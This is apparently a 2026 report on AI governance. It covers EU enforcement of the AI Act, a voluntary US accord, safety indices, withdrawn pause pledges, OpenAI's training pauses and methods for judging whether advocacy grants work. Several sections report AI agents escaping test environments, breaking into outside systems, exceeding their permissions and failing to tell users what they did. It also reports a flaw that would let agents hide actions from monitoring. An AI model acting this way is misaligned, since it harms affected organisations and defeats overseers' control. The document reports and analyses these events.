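This is the first edition of a planned annual series, so it doesn't yet show whether governments are improving. A second edition with the same questions would be more useful than the first.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a binding rule moving through the stages. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, a delay that could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives soon.

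Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had asked the largest companies what safeguards they had, how they had used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market. The Act requires this testing and monitoring for very capable models.

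By then the Commission had a more urgent reason to ask, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

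Virkkunen convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which of the incidents occurred in Europe. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

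On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

| Type of action | Position in early December 2026 |
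|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent to the largest providers from August, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Formal proceedings | None announced; reportedly planned for December or January |
| Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model | None announced |
| Fines | None |

The EU has therefore only just entered the third stage, and Regnier's "fully enforced" was true of the legal powers but not of their use. Press coverage could easily have misled somebody tracking milestones. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. In an everyday sense it was, but seven weeks later the Commission still hadn't announced a formal case. Anyone who sets "the EU opens an investigation" as a milestone should specify which legal step counts.

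Four months is also a short time. A regulator that intends to impose a large fine has to gather evidence that will hold up in court, and it normally begins with information requests. The lack of fines so far is weak evidence that the EU won't enforce the law. The evidence would be much stronger if the Commission still had no formal case after another year of similar incidents.

The requests have already exposed a problem with incident reporting. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. An indicator that tracked only whether companies file reports would have shown success. A better indicator would be the share of known incidents that the Office heard about first from the company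 responsible.

A legal dispute could limit what enforcement achieves. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. KultureGeek points to Article 55, under which providers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce risks from development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do this.

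The answer matters beyond these two cases because companies may keep models that speed up AI research to themselves, as some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. If the Act doesn't apply to a model until it is on sale or has escaped, the EU could enforce its rules perfectly and still have no authority over some of the most dangerous systems.

Enforcement will also show whether the EU is willing to face political backlash. Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both of these companies are American. An order requiring one of them to change its testing would be much stronger evidence than the opening of a case, because issuing it would require the Commission to withstand that pressure.

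### An accord without a regulator

The United States took a very different approach on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

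The accord is therefore evidence of adoption only. The auditors and the overseer could give it some capacity, but its third stage must depend on something other than law, such as bad publicity or the loss of government contracts. Signing the accord, like publishing a safety policy, required little of the companies. It also let them show concern about safety while several US states were investigating the agent incidents.

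The accord may still have one advantage over the AI Act. An auditor who examines a company's internal controls could look at models long before release, when the EU's authority is in doubt. Whether that happens depends on who the auditors are, what they can see and whether they publish anything. The first real evidence of this advantage would be a company delaying a model because its auditor objected.

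An earlier set of promises to the White House gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on matters such as security and testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against it.

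OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. The average for that promise was about 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the study measures only what companies have disclosed. A company with good security may have kept the details private, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. High scores are also hard to credit to the commitment, since a company may have tested its models anyway because its customers wanted it to. Even so, the results are discouraging for the accord, because companies could have raised their scores just by publishing some evidence, and many didn't.

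### Report cards for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of practices. Its latest index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, came out in July 2026 and covers nine developers. Seven researchers and governance experts graded them using public data and information the companies supplied. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, they looked at six things: how each company assesses risks, what harm its products already cause, its safety framework, its work on existential threats, how it governs itself and how openly it shares information.

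*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai ranked between Meta and the three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which placed seventh, eighth and ninth. No company got an A in any category, and the reviewers judged the industry's efforts on existential threats "entirely inadequate".

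The grades depend partly on how much a company tells the reviewers. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Three of these four failed, while all five companies that answered passed. Companies that neglect safety may also ignore surveys, or the reviewers may have had less to give them credit for. It isn't clear from the index which explanation is right. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anybody can download and modify.

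The index mostly covers the first two stages, with some evidence of the fourth, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models. Its connection to the fifth stage looks weak. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it had broadened its own tests and worked with various external testers. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped during a test and attacked another company.

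The incident shows that a company can assess risk better than its rivals and still fail to contain its own models. A grade relative to other companies doesn't measure whether the best of them is good enough. One incident doesn't show that the grade was wrong, though, because a company that runs more dangerous tests has more chances for a test to go wrong, and a less careful developer might never have noticed the failure.

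### Promises that companies take back

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

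Anthropic gave competition as a central reason. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This argument is serious because it is unclear whether a lone pause would do more good than harm. A pause removes one source of danger but may also reduce the influence of a company that takes the danger seriously.

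But the change removes much of what made the promise valuable. Suppose two leading developers are six weeks apart, and each will pause only if it has a six-month lead. If both discover the same dangerous ability in their models, neither will stop, even if both would gladly stop together. The condition releases a company from its promise in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone doesn't work, the remedy is a shared rule like the one a coordinated slowdown would need.

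Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These three and Anthropic are the four highest-ranked companies in the index. The reviewers also noted that all four had once banned military uses of their technology and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

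Governments reverse themselves too. On 12 June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, on national security grounds. This costly restriction on a powerful model was well into the third stage, but the government lifted it on 30 June.

Anyone who tracks milestones needs to check whether the old ones still hold. Suppose a tracker recorded ten pause commitments in 2024 and two new ones since, while companies weakened four of the original ten. A running total would show twelve, but only eight would remain at their original strength. An indicator that counts only new commitments can never fall, so it can't show when existing ones weaken. Laws are usually more durable because a legislature has to vote to repeal them, whereas a company can often replace its own policy without anyone else's consent.

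### OpenAI's pauses

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most important work, a bigger sacrifice than it had visibly made for any pledge. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

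OpenAI's second, broader pause began in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India's report at the time gave 20 September, which fits better with when OpenAI announced the pause. If the later date is right, the pause lasted at most eleven days.

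OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its leading model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met requirements for staying within its task, getting permission for certain actions and telling users what it had done, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November, it was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

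These decisions belong to the fourth stage because OpenAI lost training time and a product launch while competing fiercely with other companies. Nobody has published an estimate of the losses. They may have been modest for a company of its size, since the pauses were short and OpenAI could keep selling the previous model version.

OpenAI presents the decisions as its safety process at work. It describes a series of reviews that a model must pass between research and public release, and says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards. The cancelled release is the best evidence for this account. The company's own tests found the fault, and it withheld the model before it could harm customers. An insincere company could have lowered its standards or described the fault as minor.

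The timing supports a less flattering account, because each training pause followed an escape. Almost any company would stop to fix a security flaw that its own model had just exploited, even if it had never promised to. The safety policies that OpenAI had before July did not prevent the first escape. OpenAI said in November that it had strengthened its safeguards and alignment requirements since that incident. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools.

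OpenAI was also under growing outside pressure. By the autumn, it faced questions from the European Commission and investigations by several US states, and the Australian government had criticised it for taking almost three months to report that an agent had got into government systems. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to go beyond what it had permission to do, a fault close to the behaviour behind these complaints. Releasing it in October would have been a large legal and commercial risk, so self-interest could also explain the decision.

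The incidents are probably the better explanation for the two training pauses. The cancelled release is harder to judge, and both accounts may be partly right. The escapes seem to have led OpenAI to adopt stricter standards, which may then have stopped a model that the old ones would have let through. That would still be a governance success, but rules written after an accident would come too late for the worst accidents.

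OpenAI's later conduct could help settle the question. If it held back a profitable model in a quiet year because of a fault outsiders didn't know about, while a rival was selling something similar, incidents and public pressure would not explain the decision. If it relaxed the new rules once attention moved elsewhere, the case that pressure had produced them would be much stronger.

The fact that the pauses happened does not show that they made anybody safer. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. But outsiders have not confirmed all of its repairs. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from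 monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The UK's AI Security Institute has come closer to measuring the risk itself. In its cybersecurity trials, OpenAI and Anthropic agents took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had made some of the tasks difficult or impossible to complete as intended, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

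The figure is still valuable because somebody could repeat the trials on later models under the same conditions, but they would need many more runs to detect an improvement. If new safeguards halved the true rate, about 5 runs in 122 would go wrong, and a fall from 10 to 5 could easily happen by chance.

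## Crediting progress to governance work

Suppose the UK institute repeats its trials next year, with enough runs to rule out chance, and finds that agents take unauthorised actions in 2% of runs instead of 8%. That would be good news, but it wouldn't show why the rate fell. The companies may have responded to a new rule, or they may have wanted to avoid losing customers after another escape. If the rule mattered, several groups probably worked on it, and each group's donors would want to know whether their money made the difference.

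Evaluators have to ask separately whether the world improved, whether governance work helped, and whether the improvement depended on a particular organisation or grant. Otherwise, they can easily mistake a safer world for proof that one grant worked.

### Contribution and counterfactual impact

Attribution means crediting a result, or a stated share of it, to a particular cause. A group has made a contribution if its work helped bring the result about. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group, including whatever others would have done in its place.

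In a vote, a member's contribution can be very different from their counterfactual impact. In a parliament of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes. If it passes by 60 to 40, all 60 supporters contributed, but none of them had any counterfactual impact, because the bill would still have passed with 59. If it passes by 51 to 49, each of the 51 supporters has a counterfactual impact of one law, because the bill would have failed without their vote. Adding up the members' counterfactual impacts gives no laws in the first case and 51 in the second, although only one law passed in each.

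A donor deciding whether to renew a single grant needs the counterfactual figure. But a funder that applied it to each group in turn could cut all of them, because no single group was necessary, and so lose the law. Large funders therefore also need to ask what groups achieved together.

Sometimes a group only makes a result happen sooner. If a law would have passed two years later anyway, the group's impact is the two extra years that the law is in place. This may not matter much for most laws, but it could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives during those two years.

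### Why advocacy resists measurement

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt described the difficulty in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). According to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, they define "advocacy" to include every form of research as well as persuasion and lobbying, so the term covers most AI governance work.

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades, and hundreds of millions of dollars, on research, media work and grassroots organising, and Congress passed the reform in 2010. Supporters of limits on carbon emissions ran a similar campaign for more than a decade, with help from large businesses and Al Gore's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Somebody who looked only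 at the results would have drawn opposite conclusions about much the same tactics.

Health care reform also had too many causes for any one group to claim credit for it. Academics at Dartmouth College had shown how to contain costs, and organisers who worked on different issues had helped elect sympathetic politicians. Teles and Schmitt warn that many groups will still present themselves as the decisive force.

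Long delays between work and results make it harder to judge the work while it is under way. Campaigners spent years on quiet persuasion and lawsuits before the repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the US military's policy on gay service members, in 2010. A funder who had checked for results halfway through might have stopped funding them.

Opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show public support, but it became nearly useless when everybody did it. A tactic's past success is therefore only weak evidence that it will work again.

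Some successes are hard to recognise because they consist of preventing a change. For example, a climate group's plan for 2025 included protecting a federal loan programme from cuts. If the group succeeded, outsiders would only see the programme carry on as before. It is also hard for outsiders to recognise when an AI group has blocked a harmful bill, because most bills fail anyway.

In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. The advocates' preparation puts the bullet in the gun, but when it fires depends on chance. If we take the numbers literally, a perfectly prepared group has about a 5% chance of success during a three-year grant. Suppose an unprepared group has no chance, and a funder initially thinks there is a 50% probability that a group is prepared. Three years of failure should lower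 that probability only to about 49%.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge whole organisations and portfolios of grants over the longest practical period. They want evaluators who know the politics well enough to work like intelligence analysts, piecing together unreliable reports. Other advocates usually know who has influence, though they may judge rivals too harshly and friends too generously.

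Professional evaluators accepted much of this, but answered in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field has more to offer than randomised trials. Evaluators help advocates set out their assumptions about how change will happen, then return later to find out which were wrong. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) uses a business advocacy programme in Tanzania to argue that evaluators can assess both the process and the outcomes. Teles told Firetail that he was not "a complete measurement nihilist". He thinks organisations should measure things that help them improve, but worries that this turns into auditing once donors start looking at the measurements.

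### Writing forecasts down

In 2026 an adviser to large donors argued that AI governance needs better monitoring more than almost any other cause that effective altruists support. He distinguished monitoring, which tracks whether a project is doing what it planned, from evaluation, which assesses what it achieved. Evaluation is very hard in this field, but he thought monitoring was fairly easy and that donors weren't asking for it. A Berlin think tank had found that 13 of 22 major donors who earn money to give it away couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. These 13 included four of the six donors who worked at frontier AI companies.

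One grantee reported that it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed for more detail, it said that only four of them (20%) had led to any action, even partial. That could be a poor result or a very good one. If the government already planned to do all four, the group achieved nothing, but one important change that would not otherwise have happened could justify the whole grant. The rate also depends on how ambitious the recommendations were, since a group could reach 80% by recommending policies that ministers were already about to announce.

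He proposes that the donor and the group agree in writing on a handful of outcomes before any money moves. The group gives each outcome a probability, and they score the results once a year, including the failures. The climate group gave a 65% chance that Congress would pass a bipartisan bill on permits for energy projects, and a 25% chance that the group would save the loan programme. It could instead have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers, a target it could have met whatever happened to the laws.

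Stating a probability of success for each goal discourages both boasting and excessive caution. Fundraisers who list five impressive goals have to admit how unlikely each one is, and a group that is 95% sure of meeting every one of its goals may be aiming too low. Probabilities also make failure easier to interpret. If a funder makes eight independent grants and correctly gives each a one-in-eight chance of major success, there is still a 34% chance that all eight fail.

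A few forecasts can't show whether one group is well calibrated, that is, whether things it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. A funder with 200 grants and three forecasts on each could learn a lot from the 600 results. This fits Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge portfolios.

Their strongest objection is that a group may hit an interim target and still damage its cause, because a modest law can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert opponents before the larger fight. Plans also go out of date. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) gives the example of a key supporter in government losing their job. A group should be free to change its targets when that happens, as long as it keeps the old forecasts on record.

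One commenter who worked inside an organisation said that monitoring takes more than the half day the adviser had suggested, even for a single funder, and much longer when several funders each want their own indicators. The adviser agreed that funders should share indicators. He thought reporting on a plan like the climate group's would take under ten minutes, and that most of the extra time went into explaining why targets had been missed.

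Another commenter proposed indicators for different kinds of group, such as whether a definition from a named publication appears in a law, or whether former trainees hold government jobs. The adviser thought the jobs weren't enough. He recalled an organisation proudly reporting that someone it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before the organisation reported this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

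### The dispute over formal criteria

In a seven-part series in 2025, the former head of a Washington advocacy group claimed that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety applied no formal criteria to most applications for governance work. The five were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. He had a personal stake in the argument, because his group had closed after several of these funders turned it down.

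His model was the system he had once used to assess services for homeless people in about 30 American counties. Each application earned points under published rules, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as promised. AI safety funders sent him rejections without scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy told him that his group's counterfactual impact did not meet its especially high bar for that type of organisation, but did not say how it had estimated the impact or what the bar was.

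His claim is too strong if "formal criteria" means any written standards. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, although it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those with an average above a threshold, most recently 2.9. Longview included numerical predictions when it recommended a grant to donors. But none of these organizations seems to have published a rule that connected particular results to particular scores.

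He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he did not think any correction affected his main point. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund had formal criteria, and that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but later decided that correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

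A $2 million project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 micro-dooms, at $20,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion could achieve implies $100 million each. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures, which differ by a factor of 5,000, so putting such a number on a scoring sheet would add very little.

The series proposed simpler metrics for work with Congress. A third grantmaker had objected that groups would chase the numbers, as Goodhart's law predicts, by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. The author answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. Each of his metrics below has an obvious weakness and at least a partial remedy.

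| Metric | How a group could inflate it | A version that is harder to inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with politicians | Book many short meetings with junior staff | Count meetings that senior officials asked for |
| Events that attract politicians | Invite a famous speaker | Count guests who later act on the issue |
| Favourable mentions in mainstream media | Comment on every AI story | Count articles that explain the group's proposal |
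| Endorsements in congressional press releases | Ask friendly offices to add its name | Ask the offices in confidence what the group changed |
| Edits to bills | Suggest trivial changes of wording | Count changes to legal duties that survive in the final law |

Even the better versions measure influence, which can do harm. The author compared his approach to a restaurant inspection, where the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. But people agree that a clean kitchen makes food safer, whereas specialists still disagree about whether some AI laws would lower risk. He also thought that cheating on a good scoring system would rarely be worth the trouble for a million-dollar grant, but this is less convincing when the grant pays most of a group's salaries.

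His criticism applies most strongly to funders that rely on judgment without enough political knowledge. Teles and Schmitt trust evaluators who are close to the work they judge, but by the author's count, the funders' AI safety teams had about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to not being a Washington insider and to mainly deferring to people who were. The same staff would probably write a scoring system with the same gaps, so the author's other recommendation, to hire experienced advocates and grantmakers, looks more important.

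Funders now have less time to judge each application. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) typically needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Deciding quickly may be sensible if transformative AI is close, but it makes a written forecast more valuable because there is less other evidence of what the funder expected.

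### What organisations offer as evidence

The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a research and training organisation, shows that its spending nearly doubled over the year to $11.9 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) makes broader claims about more than a decade of grants. Most of what the two documents report is closer to inputs, such as spending, than to impact.

| Claim | Kind | Outside confirmation offered |
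|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 | Input | None |
| GovAI produced 28 papers and reports, some of them with other institutions | Output | Yes, since anybody can read them |
| GovAI trained 81 fellows | Output | None, and the director's introduction gives 74 |
| A GovAI researcher was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Output, with a possible outcome | None, but easy to check |
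| About 60% of GovAI's fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later | Outcome | None |
| Over 80% of graduates of MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving funds, work full-time in AI safety and security | Outcome | None, since the figure comes from MATS |
| Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security | Outcome, with a claim to have caused it | None |

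Neither organisation puts a figure on how much it has lowered the risk of catastrophe. This is reasonable, but it contrasts with the letter's claim that Coefficient Giving's global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives.

Even inputs can be hard to confirm. The letter reports more than 200 grants for technical safety. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists 226 grants from the same funder for all its AI safety work that year. That would leave fewer than 26 for its other AI safety work, which seems low, so the two sources may be counting different things.

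GovAI's 60% is the most useful figure in its report because it measures how many fellows had governance jobs after the programme ended. But GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for every fellow, and people selected from so many applicants might well have found jobs in the field anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 45% of those applicants also had governance jobs a year later, the fellowship would have added 15 percentage points, or about 12 people in a group of 81. Some of those 12 would have taken jobs from other good candidates.

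GovAI also mentions that companies and governments are asking it for advice more often, but doesn't say how many requests it receives. The number would be worth publishing because an official who asks for help has shown more interest than one who agrees to a meeting.

Coefficient Giving's claim about the field is plausible. It entered the field in 2015, when few philanthropists were interested, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The first MATS group had five fellows, and the programme now runs several groups a year, each with around 100. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, the grantmaker Julian Hazell (2026) likewise credits such funders with a strong record of "counterfactually seeding" organisations and careers. Whether "counterfactually" is right depends on what would have happened to the students without the grant. If another donor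 would have stepped in six months later, the grant gave the project a six-month head start, which could still be valuable in a field that grew this fast.

The letter is more careful to divide credit for progress on malaria than for progress on AI safety. Coefficient Giving helped pay for late trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, but a footnote gives much more of the credit to a member of its staff who had co-invented the vaccine as a student.

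A funder's list of work it values can be mistaken for a list of its own achievements. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen include a Californian AI safety bill among examples of valuable policy work, but say that Coefficient Giving funded only some of these examples. They also report that it funded two groups whose papers conflicted on whether AI makes biological attacks easier, which is decent evidence that it doesn't pay only for conclusions it likes.

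### Five groups and one law

Groups' claims of credit can add up to much more than was achieved. Suppose five groups work on a law that requires outside testing of powerful AI models, and when it passes, each tells its donors that it got the law passed. Between them, the donors believe they have paid for five laws, when only one was passed.

Group A drafted a clause that exempts small companies. Before the vote, a well-informed observer would have put the chance of passage at 40% with all five groups at work, and at 30% without Group A. Its work therefore added 10 percentage points. Now that the law has passed, the chance that it depended on Group A is:

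(40% − 30%) / 40% = 25%.

This is the group's counterfactual share. In ten similar campaigns, about four laws would pass with Group A's help and three without it, so one law in four would depend on the group. The formula assumes that its work never caused a bill to fail. The same calculation for the others might give:

| Group | Work | Chance of passage without it | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
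| A | Drafted the exemption | 30% | 25% |
| B | Lobbied the committee chair | 16% | 60% |
| C | Published research | 36% | 10% |
| D | Ran a public campaign | 24% | 40% |
| E | Signed a joint letter | 40% | 0% |
| All five | | 10% | 75% |

The separate shares add up to 135%, although the groups together account for only 75%. In some cases the law needed both the lobbying and the public campaign, so Groups B and D each get credit for the same success. The shares can also add up to too little when two groups do the same job. Each would then have a share near zero, because the other would have been enough.

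The difference affects decisions about the next grant. Suppose Group A spends $500,000 on each of ten campaigns, and four laws pass. It has spent $1.25 million per law passed, but only one of the four depended on its work, so the cost per additional law is $5 million. A donor who funded only one successful campaign and gave the group full credit would estimate that cost at $500,000. All these figures cover only the passage of a law, which must then be enforced and change conduct before anyone is safer.

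### Testing the estimate

The 25% figure rests on a guess about what would have happened without Group A. Process tracing can test that guess by setting out the steps through which a cause is supposed to have produced a result, then looking for the evidence each step should have left. INCLUDE, a policy research platform, similarly advises evaluators to identify the process through which change occurred and the other factors that influenced it.

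Group A's explanation is that the committee chair opposed the bill until the exemption won her over. An evaluator could check this in three ways:

1. **Dated drafts.** The evaluator compares Group A's memo with successive versions of the bill. If the exemption first appears a month after the memo, in the same unusual wording, it probably came from Group A. If an official had already written it before the memo, the explanation fails.
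2. **Officials' testimony.** The evaluator asks the chair's staff why she changed her mind, without mentioning Group A at first. People who have left office may speak more freely, and emails from the time are better than memories.
3. **Rival explanations.** Group B lobbied the chair too, and an AI accident had alarmed voters a few weeks before the vote. Each rival should leave its own traces. If the accident persuaded her, for example, her public statements should have changed after it and before she saw the exemption.

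Bayes's theorem can then be used to update the estimate with the findings. Matching wording might be 90% likely if the law depended on Group A and 60% likely if it didn't, since a group can write a clause that makes no difference to the vote. Finding matching wording would therefore raise the estimate from 25% to 33%. Suppose two former staff members then independently recall that the chair would have blocked the bill without the exemption. Their testimony might be 50% likely if the law depended on the group and 10% likely if it didn't, which would raise the estimate to 71%.

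The evaluator might instead find a letter in which the chair promised her support before Group A had written anything. If the chances of finding such a letter were 2% and 30%, the estimate would fall from 33% to about 3%. Group A might still deserve credit for the exemption itself, which could have made the law better or worse.

An evaluator could use the same method on GovAI's work in Europe by comparing drafts of the code of practice and asking the other drafters where particular safety duties came from. This would give much better evidence of GovAI's influence than the vice-chair's title does.

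The best evidence will often be private. Officials may not want to admit that an outside group wrote part of a law, and a group that boasts about its influence could lose the relationships it depends on. Funders can partly overcome this by paying an evaluator to interview officials in confidence and publish the method and overall finding without names. The evaluator should also talk to people who opposed the law, because they have no reason to flatter the groups that supported it.

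## How the date of transformative AI changes the value of governance work

Even if an evaluator can show that a group got a law passed, the law will lower the risk from transformative AI only if it takes effect in time. A ten-year campaign for an international inspectorate may be well worth funding if transformative AI is twenty years away, but it is worth little if transformative AI arrives in three. Nobody knows the date, so people planning governance work have to weigh how likely each date is and how much their work would achieve if transformative AI arrived then.

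### When work does the most good

In 2014 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, analyzed how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it, in a piece for the Global Priorities Project. He found one main reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best response. Somebody who drafted detailed rules for AI in 2014 could not have planned for large language models, which didn't exist yet. Ord thought that specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. It might address the wrong risk, or somebody else might do it later anyway with better tools.

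Course setting, which means finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction, is worth more the earlier it happens. Suppose funders plan to spend $100 million a year on AI governance for ten years, and half of each year's money would go to a goal that turns out to be useless. A study that reveals this after one year lets them redirect $450 million. If the same study came after eight years, they could redirect only $100 million.

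Self-improvement is also more valuable when it starts early. A government that teaches its inspectors to test AI models in 2027 gets five more years of competent inspection than one that waits until 2032. Ord limits this argument to gains that last without much upkeep, and skill at testing one generation of models may not last long.

Growth is similar, but it can compound. A programme that prepares five people for jobs in AI policy adds more than five careers if some of them later train others. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once the easiest recruits have joined, though, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

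The last reason is serial depth, meaning that some work has to happen in stages and adding people doesn't remove the wait between them. Before inspectors can enforce an AI treaty, researchers have to invent ways to verify compliance, governments have to test and negotiate them, and parliaments have to ratify the result. Ord gave an example from the Cold War in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were giving up bombers. Somebody eventually proposed sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find solutions like this only after working on a problem for quite a long time.

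He was less certain about serial depth than about the other effects, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of two years at most. Treaties probably need a longer one, since governments negotiate slowly.

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 25 years away. The median among respondents who ranked in the top 100 AI researchers was 2050, about 35 years away.

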